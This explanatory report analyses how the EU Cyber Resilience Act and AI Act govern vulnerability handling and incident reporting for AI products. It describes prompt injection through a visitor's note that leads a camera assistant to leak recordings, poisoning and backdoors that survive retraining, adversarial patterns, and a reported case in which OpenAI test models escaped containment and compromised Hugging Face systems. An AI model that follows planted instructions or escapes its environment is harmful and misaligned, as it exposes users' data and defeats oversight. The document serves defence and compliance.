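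Defences for image models are better but incomplete. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that still classified about 74% of pictures correctly after an attacker made small changes to them. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The result does not directly show how well the camera would resist a printed coat, which can change far more of the picture than the test allowed but has to work from many angles and in changing light.

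Restricting a model's permissions can prevent leaks even when the model fails to resist an attack. If the camera's ordinary code blocks every recording from being sent until the owner approves, an assistant that follows every malicious note still can't leak a recording unless the owner approves by mistake.

#### Regressions after retraining

A regression is a new fault caused by fixing an old one. The toy detector from earlier shows why retraining tends to cause regressions. Its weights were 0.6 and −0.2, and it reported a person when the score exceeded 0.5. Suppose burglars discover that a crawling intruder, with a height of 1 and a speed of 1, scores 0.4 and goes undetected.

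The company trains the detector on one picture of a crawling intruder, whose score should be 1. The error is 0.6, so each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, giving 0.66 and −0.14. The intruder now scores 0.52, and the camera reports a person. But consider a passing car with a height of 2 and a speed of 4:

| Picture | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling intruder (1, 1) | 0.4, no person | 0.52, person |
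| Passing car (2, 4) | 0.4, no person | 0.76, person |

The fix worked, but the camera now raises a false alarm for cars. The car's score changed because it depends on the same two weights as the intruder's score, and the company trained only on the picture of the intruder. Weights of 0.84 and −0.32 would also have given the intruder 0.52 and would have left the car at 0.4.

Large models have similar problems. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless examples could unintentionally weaken their refusal of harmful requests. Further training may also fail to remove the original fault. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor survived three stages of clean training. The company should therefore keep every attack it has found as a test, and run all these tests before releasing new weights.

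### Whether a lower success rate is remediation

A company may have no remedy that stops an attack completely. If it reduces a prompt injection's success rate from 50% to 5%, it has to decide whether it has remediated the vulnerability or only made it harder to exploit.

Lowering an attack's success rate can be enough to "remediate" a vulnerability if the remaining risk is acceptable for the product, even though the word suggests removing the problem. This is because point (2) of Part II ties the duty to the risk, point (7) refers to vulnerabilities being "fixed or mitigated", and Article 14 refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure".

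Whether an attack's success rate is acceptable depends heavily on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |

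A visitor who can hold up 50 notes will probably succeed even at the 5% rate. If the camera stops reading notes after three suspicious ones, the chance of success at that rate falls to 14%. Both figures understate the attacker's chances because they treat the attempts as independent, whereas a real attacker learns from each failure.

The company also cannot justify a 14% risk just by declaring that it tolerates it. SCHUTZWERK reports that under the final guidance, a company cannot show that it has dealt with a risk adequately by citing only cost, commercial strategy or its own risk tolerance. The risk must be judged against what the product's users and purpose require. A 14% risk may be fine for an assistant that can only change the volume, but it is hard to defend for one that can send out recordings from a child's bedroom when an approval step would remove most of the risk.

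If nothing reduces the risk enough, Article 13(21) also applies. It requires a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not comply to correct it immediately, or to withdraw or recall it as appropriate.

### Separating security fixes from new features

Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible", so that users do not have to accept new functions just to stay secure (Recital 57).

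A company can fix conventional software by correcting a few lines, but retraining a model may change every weight. The toy detector's false alarms for cars show that retraining can also change behaviour the company didn't mean to change. On a very strict reading, no retrained model could count as a pure security update.

Under a more sensible reading, an update adds a function only if the company intended it to. An accidental change in how the detector treats cars is then a defect to test for. If the company also teaches the detector to recognise parcels, it is adding a function. It could start from the weights already on users' cameras, train one version on the attack pictures alone, and release the parcel version later. This costs more because the company has to test two models, but it is technically feasible, and the text has no exception for cost.

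Separating security improvements from new abilities is less practical for the hosted assistant, because its provider may deliver both in a single model. The camera company can still limit what changes for the user by keeping the camera's list of permitted commands the same.

Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the final guidance, even a security update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or brings risks not foreseen in the original assessment.

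### The support period

The support period must reflect how long people will use the product, and must normally be at least five years. The manufacturer must consider what users reasonably expect, the nature of the product and any EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider competitors' support periods and how long suppliers will support components that provide core functions. It must tell buyers at least the month and year in which support ends and, where feasible, notify users through the product when that date arrives.

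Detection is a core function of the camera, so the company may consider how long the detector's base model will be supported. But a short-lived base model cannot reduce the minimum support period. If people will use the camera for eight years and the base model's developer promises two years of fixes, the company has to plan for the other six.

#### When a base model loses its developer

The company might sell the camera in 2028 with support until 2036, and the base model's developer might stop work in 2029. A manufacturer that closes down must warn the authorities and its users, but the developer of a free model is often not a manufacturer, so it may stop without telling anyone.

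The camera company's duties continue, because Article 13(8) covers vulnerabilities in a product "including its components". The company can fine-tune the abandoned model itself, if it kept the weights and the licence allows changes, or it can move to another base model. It probably can't fully retrain the model, since few developers publish their original data. The company should keep the base weights, its own training images, the training code and the old attack tests from the start, because it may need them long after the engineers who used them have left.

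The hosted assistant is more fragile because the provider can retire the language model behind it, leaving the camera company with no copy to maintain. A contract could guarantee both notice and a replacement.

Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions of its software can stop fixing vulnerabilities in all but the latest, provided that users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for their equipment. SCHUTZWERK explains that these extra costs include new hardware but not ordinary testing and configuration. If the company sold its detector as an app and the new version needed a faster phone, it would have to keep fixing the old version for customers whose phones could not run the new one.

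Recital 61 encourages manufacturers to consider releasing the source code after support ends, so that others can take over maintenance. For a camera with a learned detector, anyone correcting the detector would also need its weights and preferably the training images, which may contain faces that the company has no right to publish.

### What a manufacturer must report, and when

Article 14 covers actively exploited vulnerabilities in the product and severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the update channel.

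| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

In the early warning, the company need only name the EU countries where it knows its product is available and, for an incident, say whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The fuller notification describes the product, the general nature of the attack and any measures the company or its users can take. The final report adds the severity and impact, details of the fix and anything the company knows about the attacker.

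For an exploited vulnerability, a mitigating measure is enough to start the 14-day deadline for the final report. If the company switches off note-reading on Wednesday, the report is due two weeks later, even if retraining takes another three months.

A manufacturer may have to report poisoned training data as a severe incident. An incident is severe even if it is only "capable of" harming the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Under recital 68, such an incident can occur in the manufacturer's development process. If an intruder changes labels in the company's image store and the company ships a detector trained on them, it probably has to report the intrusion, even if no burglar has used the resulting backdoor. If the company finds the false labels before training a detector on them, the case for reporting is much weaker, because users were never at greater risk.

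#### When a manufacturer becomes aware

The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. Under the final guidance, according to SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment shows with a "reasonable degree of certainty" that somebody is exploiting the vulnerability in its own product, or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security. A suspicious signal does not start the deadlines, but the manufacturer must assess it without delay. SCHUTZWERK also cites an example from Germany's BSI, in which a vulnerability does not count as actively exploited just because someone has published an attack that nobody has been seen using.

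Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), tells manufacturers not to delay the early warning for a deep technical analysis. This suits models because engineers may know that a prompt injection worked long before they can explain why.

The CRA does not prescribe how a manufacturer should look for exploitation, according to Sorena. A company could therefore remain unaware by monitoring very little, although poor monitoring could breach other duties, such as the requirement for products to log security-related activity. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware, so the company has to be able to show this from its own records.

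#### The reporting platform

Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which ENISA has run since 11 September 2026. Each notification goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes its main cybersecurity decisions. That CSIRT forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a notification sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, and the manufacturer would have to resubmit it.

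The platform has no interface for automatic submissions, so staff must enter each report by hand. It does not yet accept the voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses that Article 15 allows anyone to make. Open-source software stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027.

Sharing an unfixed vulnerability widely is risky, especially if one prompt works on dozens of products. A CSIRT can delay passing on a notification in exceptional circumstances, for example when a fix is imminent. A delegated act of 11 December 2025 sets the conditions for a delay, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

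The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission allowed manufacturers to limit technical details to the customers concerned if wider publication would help attackers.

Authorities cannot fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability.

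#### Older products

The reporting duties cover every product within the CRA's scope, including those sold before the law existed. A camera that the company stopped selling in 2022 is covered if it was placed on the EU market. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre describes the duties as applying to older products that are "currently available on the EU market", but Article 69(3) contains no such condition.

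A company must report a flaw if it learns after 11 September 2026 that attackers are using it, even if it already knew the flaw existed. It does not have to report the flaw if it knew of the exploitation before that date.

Addleshaw Goddard notes that reporting duties continue after the support period ends, but vulnerability-handling duties do not. In 2040 the company might have to tell the authorities and affected users that burglars are defeating a detector from 2028, but not have to retrain it. Users would at least know to stop relying on the camera.

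#### Flaws in shared components

Under the final guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers can exploit it, and have exploited it, in that manufacturer's own product. Suppose 30 manufacturers build cameras on the same base model, and burglars use a backdoor in the model against one brand. Only that brand's manufacturer must report it. The other 29 may report it voluntarily, and they still have to handle the vulnerability.

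The Irish guidance is less precise. It tells manufacturers to report once they confirm that their product is "affected", which a cautious company could read as including products that contain the flaw but have not been attacked. The narrower reading fits Article 14 better, because an actively exploited vulnerability must be "contained in" the product concerned.

SCHUTZWERK suggests asking whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it and whether anyone is exploiting it in that product. For a fine-tuned model, answering even the first question may require experiments, because further training may have weakened or removed a backdoor in the base model.

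### A worked example: the delivery note

In the previous section, an attacker held up a note with instructions for the camera's assistant to send out recordings. In the following timeline, this attack happens in March 2028.

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher publishes a video of the attack on the researcher's own camera | The company must handle the vulnerability, but nobody has maliciously exploited it |
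| 6 March, 09:00 | A customer complains that a stranger has a clip from her camera | The company must investigate promptly |
| 6 March, 15:00 | The log shows that the camera read a note and then sent the clip to an unknown address; the customer says she never asked for this | The company is aware, and the clock starts |
| 7 March, 15:00 | | Early warning due |
| 8 March, 12:00 | The company disables note-reading on all cameras | A mitigating measure is available |
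| 9 March, 15:00 | | Fuller notification due |
| 22 March | | Final report due |
| 20 April | The company restores note-reading with an approval step | The company publishes details of the fix |

The evidence at 15:00 on 6 March is strong because it connects the note, the command and the leak, and the owner confirms that she did not give permission. Each piece would be weaker alone. A record of an outgoing clip does not show that an attacker caused it, since owners send clips too. A picture of a malicious note shows an attempt, but if the camera blocked the command, there was no exploitation to report.

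The company could establish all this only because the camera recorded where each command came from. If the log had shown only "clip sent", and not whether the request came from the owner's voice or a visitor's note, the investigation might have taken weeks. The company can record the source of a command without keeping every picture, which helps it meet the duty to process no more data than necessary.

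It is harder to prove that someone exploited the detector, because the main sign is a missing alert. Suppose a customer has footage of a burglar in a patterned coat whom the camera failed to report. The company could rerun the detector on the footage with the pattern digitally covered. If the detector now finds the burglar, the pattern probably caused the failure. This test would not show whether the burglar chose the coat for its pattern, but a series of similar burglaries would make coincidence unlikely.

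### Telling the model's developer

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. Model weights on their own are probably not a component, so the duty may not strictly apply to them. The reasons for the duty still apply, because a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot warn anyone else about it.

Under the draft guidance, the duty covers only flaws in the component itself, not flaws caused by how a manufacturer combines it with other code. The delivery-note attack mostly falls into the second group, because the leak happened when the camera acted on the model's output without asking the owner. The company does not have to report it to the model's provider, although the Commission encourages manufacturers to share such findings. The duty would cover a backdoor in the downloaded detector if it was there from the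 start, so the company should test the original weights as well as its fine-tuned version before reporting it.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance manufacturers should use the maintainer's own reporting channel if there is one. They need not report a flaw that they can confirm the maintainer already knows about, or one in a component that no longer has a maintainer.

A manufacturer that has developed a fix must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. For software, it can send a few changed lines that the maintainer can inspect and merge. New weights are much less useful, because they also contain everything else the company trained its detector to do. The attack images and a description of the test would probably help more, if the company has the right to share them.

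#### CVE identifiers

Companies can coordinate more easily if they all use the same identifier for a flaw, such as its CVE number. ENISA's platform has fields for CVE numbers and European vulnerability database numbers, but a manufacturer can report a flaw that has neither.

Prompt injection vulnerabilities in particular products can receive CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. The CVE covers the flaw in Copilot, not the general susceptibility of language models to prompt injection.

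It seems best to assign one vulnerability identifier to each specific fault. An identifier for "language models can follow malicious instructions" would match every product with a language model and would not help anyone decide what to fix. A separate identifier for every fine-tuned copy of a faulty model would be unmanageable. For a backdoor, one entry could identify the original weights by their hash and warn that models derived from them may have inherited the fault.

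#### FLARE-AI

Researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models often do not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and most recorded little more about the system than the model's name. Developers consulted for the paper said they also needed to know the version and how the reporter had accessed the model, for example through a website or inside another company's product.

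The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built an open-source reporting tool. A person reporting a flaw first answers a few questions to classify it, then sees only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The tool produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

A single form for reporting a flaw to many recipients would help someone who discovers that one printed pattern defeats detectors from five companies. The form would also accept problems that are not vulnerabilities under the CRA, such as offensive output, so the reporter would not have to decide first whether a problem legally counts as a vulnerability. The main risk is that details of an unfixed flaw are more likely to leak when they are sent to many recipients. The form also cannot make recipients act on the reports.

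Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre states that only notifications through ENISA's platform satisfy the duty to report. A camera company that learned of an attack through FLARE-AI would therefore still have to report it there.

### Whether cheap flaw discovery undermines the CRA

AI agents can now search for vulnerabilities at low cost. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that this defeats much of the CRA, because the law depends on four assumptions:

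- finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill;
- a manufacturer can know which exploitable flaws a product has when it goes on sale;
- exploitation is rare and distinct enough to notice;
- manufacturers can fix flaws about as fast as others find them.

Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the CRA can still work if the first assumption fails. Manufacturers would face far more reports, but a risk-based law lets them deal with the most dangerous flaws first and document why. The other three failures are more serious. A product could pass its assessment one week, and an agent could find a serious flaw in it the next for around $100. The product would not have changed, but its declaration of conformity would be weak evidence of its actual security.

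Across 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with known exploits, the median time between disclosure and exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 86% of the planted flaws, at about $152 per task. In another test, an agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. These tests are at least a year old, and current agents are probably better.

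#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a declaration of conformity does not guarantee lasting security. The only vulnerabilities it covers are exploitable ones known when the product reaches the market, so a flaw discovered a week later does not make it false. Mayoral-Vilches anticipates this reply and calls such a declaration "technically true and practically empty". That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the CE marking as proof that a camera is secure today, but it does not identify a contradiction in the law.

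The CRA also requires the manufacturer to keep its risk assessment up to date, test the product regularly, remedy new vulnerabilities and correct any product that no longer complies. For hardware, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to every new unit, so the company cannot keep shipping cameras based on an old assessment. The claim that the CRA relies on a "one-and-done certificate" therefore leaves out much of Article 13.

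The argument is stronger on timing, because these duties help only if manufacturers can act in time. If attackers exploit a flaw on the day it is disclosed, even a prompt update comes too late for some users. The 3,549 cases show that attackers move quickly when they attack, but they don't show that attackers target most flaws, because they include only vulnerabilities for which somebody had an exploit.

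The third assumption is also sounder than Mayoral-Vilches suggests. Companies have to report an attack only when they have reliable evidence that it succeeded, so failed probes of internet-connected cameras by automated tools do not trigger the duty, however frequent they are. The more practical danger is that, if successful attacks became common, companies would have to enter thousands of reports by hand and the authorities would have to read them.

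Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws before a product goes on sale. Mayoral-Vilches agrees, and proposes that agents test and defend products continuously. In the paper's tests on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, a defensive agent contained attacks that had fully compromised the unprotected machines. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops such agents, so independent tests would be more persuasive. The CRA already allows continuous testing, since it sets no upper limit on how often a manufacturer should test.

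*Certifying Ghosts* deals with agents that attack conventional products and leaves aside flaws in AI products. The problem of speed could be worse for models. Anyone who buys the camera may be able to copy its detector and have an agent search for patterns that defeat it, without the company noticing. The company would then need to collect examples, retrain the detector and check for regressions, which usually takes longer than correcting a line of code. An independent motion sensor would help too, because it would work even against patterns nobody has found yet.

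## How the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together

Under the CRA, the camera company has to work out for itself that someone might poison its training images or design a coat to defeat its detector. The AI Act explicitly names such attacks, but only for "high-risk" systems.

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two main ways. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or identifying people by their faces. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment under that law. The "provider", who develops the system and markets it under its own name, has most of the duties, much like a manufacturer under the CRA.

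### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a European Commission page with the full text, systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against four kinds of attack:

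| Attack | Example | Nearest rule in the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabels training pictures so that a detector ignores red coats | The general duty of appropriate security |
| Model poisoning | Someone plants a backdoor in a base model before a company downloads it | Due diligence over components, if weights are components |
| Adversarial examples | A burglar wears a pattern that hides people from the detector | The general duty of appropriate security |
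| Confidentiality attacks | Someone works out whose photographs trained the model | Confidentiality of data, if the weights reveal any |

The CRA's articles and annexes name none of these attacks, and its recital 51 mentions only data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers two things that the CRA may not. It expressly includes manipulation of the training data, even though that data never enters the product. It also includes "pre-trained components used in training", which clearly cover a downloaded base model, whether or not weights count as software.

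The AI Act's list of AI-specific attacks does not include prompt injection. Prompt injection arguably counts as an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model "make a mistake", but a model that follows a malicious instruction is doing roughly what its developer trained it to do. The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's use or outputs covers prompt injection more clearly.

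Article 15 also covers conventional security. Recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 76*, refers to attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure as well as on training data and models.

### How Article 12 of the CRA works

A connected product that is also high-risk comes under both laws. Article 12(1) of the CRA, in the official text on EUR-Lex, lets its maker prove cybersecurity once instead of twice. The product counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions are met:

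1. The product meets Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

This shortcut covers cybersecurity but not accuracy or robustness. Suppose the camera company launches a second camera that names visitors by comparing their faces with a stored list. This camera is probably high-risk, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Article 12 can apply if a stranger wears printed glasses that make the camera identify him as a resident, since that is a cybersecurity problem. It does not help if the camera confuses two neighbours in fog, which is a problem of accuracy or robustness.

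Engineers often use "robustness" to cover cybersecurity as well. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, which is a good reason to treat resistance to the glasses as cybersecurity under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act too. A company that classed it as robustness might conclude that the shortcut doesn't cover it.

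### Whether the general requirements import the AI-specific ones

Annex I does not mention poisoning, so it is unclear whether a company can meet Article 15(5) without taking specific measures against it. On a generous reading, a product that meets Annex I is secure enough for both laws, and the third condition only requires the company to say so in its declaration.

The wording of the third condition counts against that reading, because the condition would be unnecessary if meeting Annex I were always enough. Recital 51, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), limits the shortcut to requirements that the declaration covers. It then provides that "for that purpose" the CRA risk assessment should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* reproduces an almost identical passage from the AI Act.

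The shortcut would still save work in that case, although a manufacturer could object that it would be circular, since a product would count as meeting Article 15 only after its maker had shown that it did. The company can use one declaration for cybersecurity, and Article 13(4) of the CRA allows its cybersecurity risk assessment to form part of the risk assessment that the AI Act requires.

The stricter reading is therefore better. For a high-risk product, the company should consider all four attacks in Article 15(5), including the two that recital 51 leaves out. The technical documentation behind the declaration will have to contain the evidence.

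Recital 51 also covers risks to fundamental rights, where relevant. For example, a company that sells recruitment software should consider whether an attacker could make the software reject applicants from one ethnic group, as well as whether an attacker could steal applicants' CVs.

If the maker of the face-recognition camera had not considered data poisoning, an authority could cite the AI Act's list of attacks, which includes it. For the original camera, which only detects people, the authority would have to argue from the CRA's general duty.

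### Who checks the product

Under Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for cybersecurity too. For most Annex III purposes, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system.

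Article 12(3) makes an exception for "important" and "critical" products. If the AI Act would let the maker assess such a product itself, but the CRA would require an outside assessment, the CRA's procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Without this exception, a company whose smart lock needed assessment by a notified body might avoid it by adding a high-risk AI function.

| Product | AI Act procedure | Who checks cybersecurity |
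|---|---|---|
| Recruitment program that employers install | Self-assessment | The manufacturer |
| Face-recognition camera without AI Act standards | Notified body | The same body, if it also meets the CRA's conditions for notified bodies |
| Face-recognition camera with AI Act standards, self-assessed | Self-assessment | A CRA notified body, unless the company also fully applies a suitable CRA standard, specification or certification scheme |

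The camera company could therefore need either one body qualified under both laws or two different procedures. At first, few bodies are likely to have experts in both network security and face recognition.

### Four products under the two laws

| Product | CRA | Article 15 | How its maker shows cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment program that employers install | Yes | Yes | Through Article 12 |
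| Home camera that detects people | Yes | Probably not | Through the CRA alone |
| Recruitment service that employers use in a browser | No | Yes | Through Article 15 directly |
| General-purpose model supplied alone | Probably not | No | Through separate AI Act duties, if the model is powerful enough |

#### The home camera

The camera needs a notified body under the CRA, but this does not make it high-risk, because the CRA is not listed in the AI Act's Annex I. The EU's law on radio equipment is listed there, and it covers wireless cameras. The detector might also be a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if it is meant to reduce risks to the health and safety of "persons or property", and those risks could include burglary.

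The Omnibus also makes that outcome unlikely. Under its new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count towards high-risk classification if a product needs it solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. A camera that needs outside assessment only for its radio or its data security should therefore not be high-risk.

#### The hosted recruitment service

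A service that employers reach only through a browser is not a product under the CRA, so its provider must meet Article 15 of the AI Act without relying on CRA compliance. If the provider also sells a phone app that relies on the service, the app is a product, the provider's own server software becomes part of it, and both laws apply.

The provider of a high-risk AI system may depend heavily on another company for the information it needs to prove compliance. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for a recruitment system. The system uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The recruitment system's provider is responsible for compliance but often lacks the technical information to prove it.

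The AI Act gives this provider more help than the CRA gives the camera company. Under Article 25(4), the provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that break Article 25(4).

#### The general-purpose model

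A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system, because it has no particular use until somebody builds it into a system. The AI Act has separate rules for such models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", to protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

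A developer that publishes only the weights of a relatively small language model probably has no cybersecurity duty under either the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act. The duty arises when another company puts the model into a camera or a recruitment system, and by then any backdoor is already in the weights.

Connected medical devices can be high-risk under the AI Act, but the CRA excludes them, so their makers must comply with both Article 15 of the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices.

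### The new dates and the gaps between them

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Union postponed these duties, partly because the supporting standards were late.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III purposes, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's main duties, including Article 12 |
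| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for products under Annex I laws |

The first gap lasts nine days, from 2 to 11 December 2027. During that time, the maker of a new recruitment program must comply with Article 15 of the AI Act but cannot yet rely on Article 12 of the CRA, which Hannes Snellman lists as applicable from 11 December. The maker could argue that it has met Article 12's conditions early, but it would be simpler to prove compliance with Article 15 directly or to launch the program two weeks later.

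The second gap lasts nearly eight months and affects products such as connected toys with a high-risk safety component. These products must meet the CRA from 11 December 2027, but Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to them until August 2028. The rules that classify them as high-risk start on the same day as Article 15, so the CRA's ordinary assessment procedures should apply until then.

The rules for older products create a much longer gap. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system is exempt from the new duties if its provider lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the relevant date and has not significantly changed the design since. The CRA instead applies to each unit of hardware. If the company sells its first face-recognition camera in November 2027, an identical unit sold in 2029 must comply with the CRA but does not have to comply with Article 15 of the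 AI Act.

This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design, which is difficult if the model needs regular retraining. The Omnibus does not specify when new weights amount to a significant design change, and that test may differ from the CRA's test for a substantial modification.

### Whether the Omnibus changed the link

The Omnibus kept the rule in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act and added a matching paragraph, Article 42(3), to the AI Act, so that people who read only the AI Act would find the rule. Recital 19 of the Omnibus states that the interplay between the two laws "should not be affected".

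The Omnibus changes which products can use the shortcut. One affected product is a connected factory robot with a learned system that stops its arm when a person approaches. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Articles 15 and 43, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

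Article 12 of the CRA still refers to Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act, so it does not help the robot's maker. The maker will probably have to follow the CRA's procedures as well as those for machinery, in line with recital 53 of the CRA. The Commission could restore a shortcut when it writes the new machinery requirements.

The Omnibus also contains three measures against duplication, but they concern the product laws in Annex I, which do not include the CRA. The Commission can lift AI Act duties that one of those laws already covers, must request standards that serve both laws at once, and must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine them.

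### Two systems for reporting incidents

The CRA requires reports of attacks on products, while the AI Act requires reports of serious harm from AI systems, whether or not an attack was involved. Serious incidents under the AI Act include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

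| | CRA | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of practice, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | A serious incident | A serious incident, including a cybersecurity breach |
| Who reports | The manufacturer | The provider | The model's provider |
| To whom | ENISA and a national response team | A national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office |
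| First deadline | 24 hours | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises many systems whose provider made the underlying model. A company that built its recruitment service on its own language model would therefore report to the AI Office, while one that used another company's model would report to a national authority.

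Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the installed recruitment program to make it reject applicants from one ethnic group. The program's maker must report the attack under the CRA within 24 hours, and probably must also report the discrimination under the AI Act within 15 days. If the same bias came from unrepresentative training data, only the AI Act would require a report. If the attacker manipulated the browser-based service instead, the CRA would not apply.

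The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The reporting duty will have little effect before December 2027, when the first systems will be classified as high-risk under the AI Act.

#### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

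In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

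The facts partly support Küsters's view. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. An accidental escape is also not what people normally mean by a real-world test.

The best counterargument comes from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, not only its deployment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the code is voluntary and exists to help companies show that they meet the AI Act, so it probably cannot create a duty for a model that the Act exempts.

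The CRA would not have filled this gap. Its reporting duties began two months later, and they fall on the maker of the attacked product, not the developer of the attacking model. An unreleased model is not a product on the market, and Hugging Face's website is a service rather than a product.

The result could be different if escaped agents broke into the home camera. Its maker must report a vulnerability that a "malicious actor" has exploited, and it is debatable whether software that no human told to attack is one. The maker could avoid this problem by instead reporting a severe incident, which includes any incident that could lead to malicious code running on the camera. A severe incident does not require malice, since the maker has to state in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

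### Vague duties and late standards

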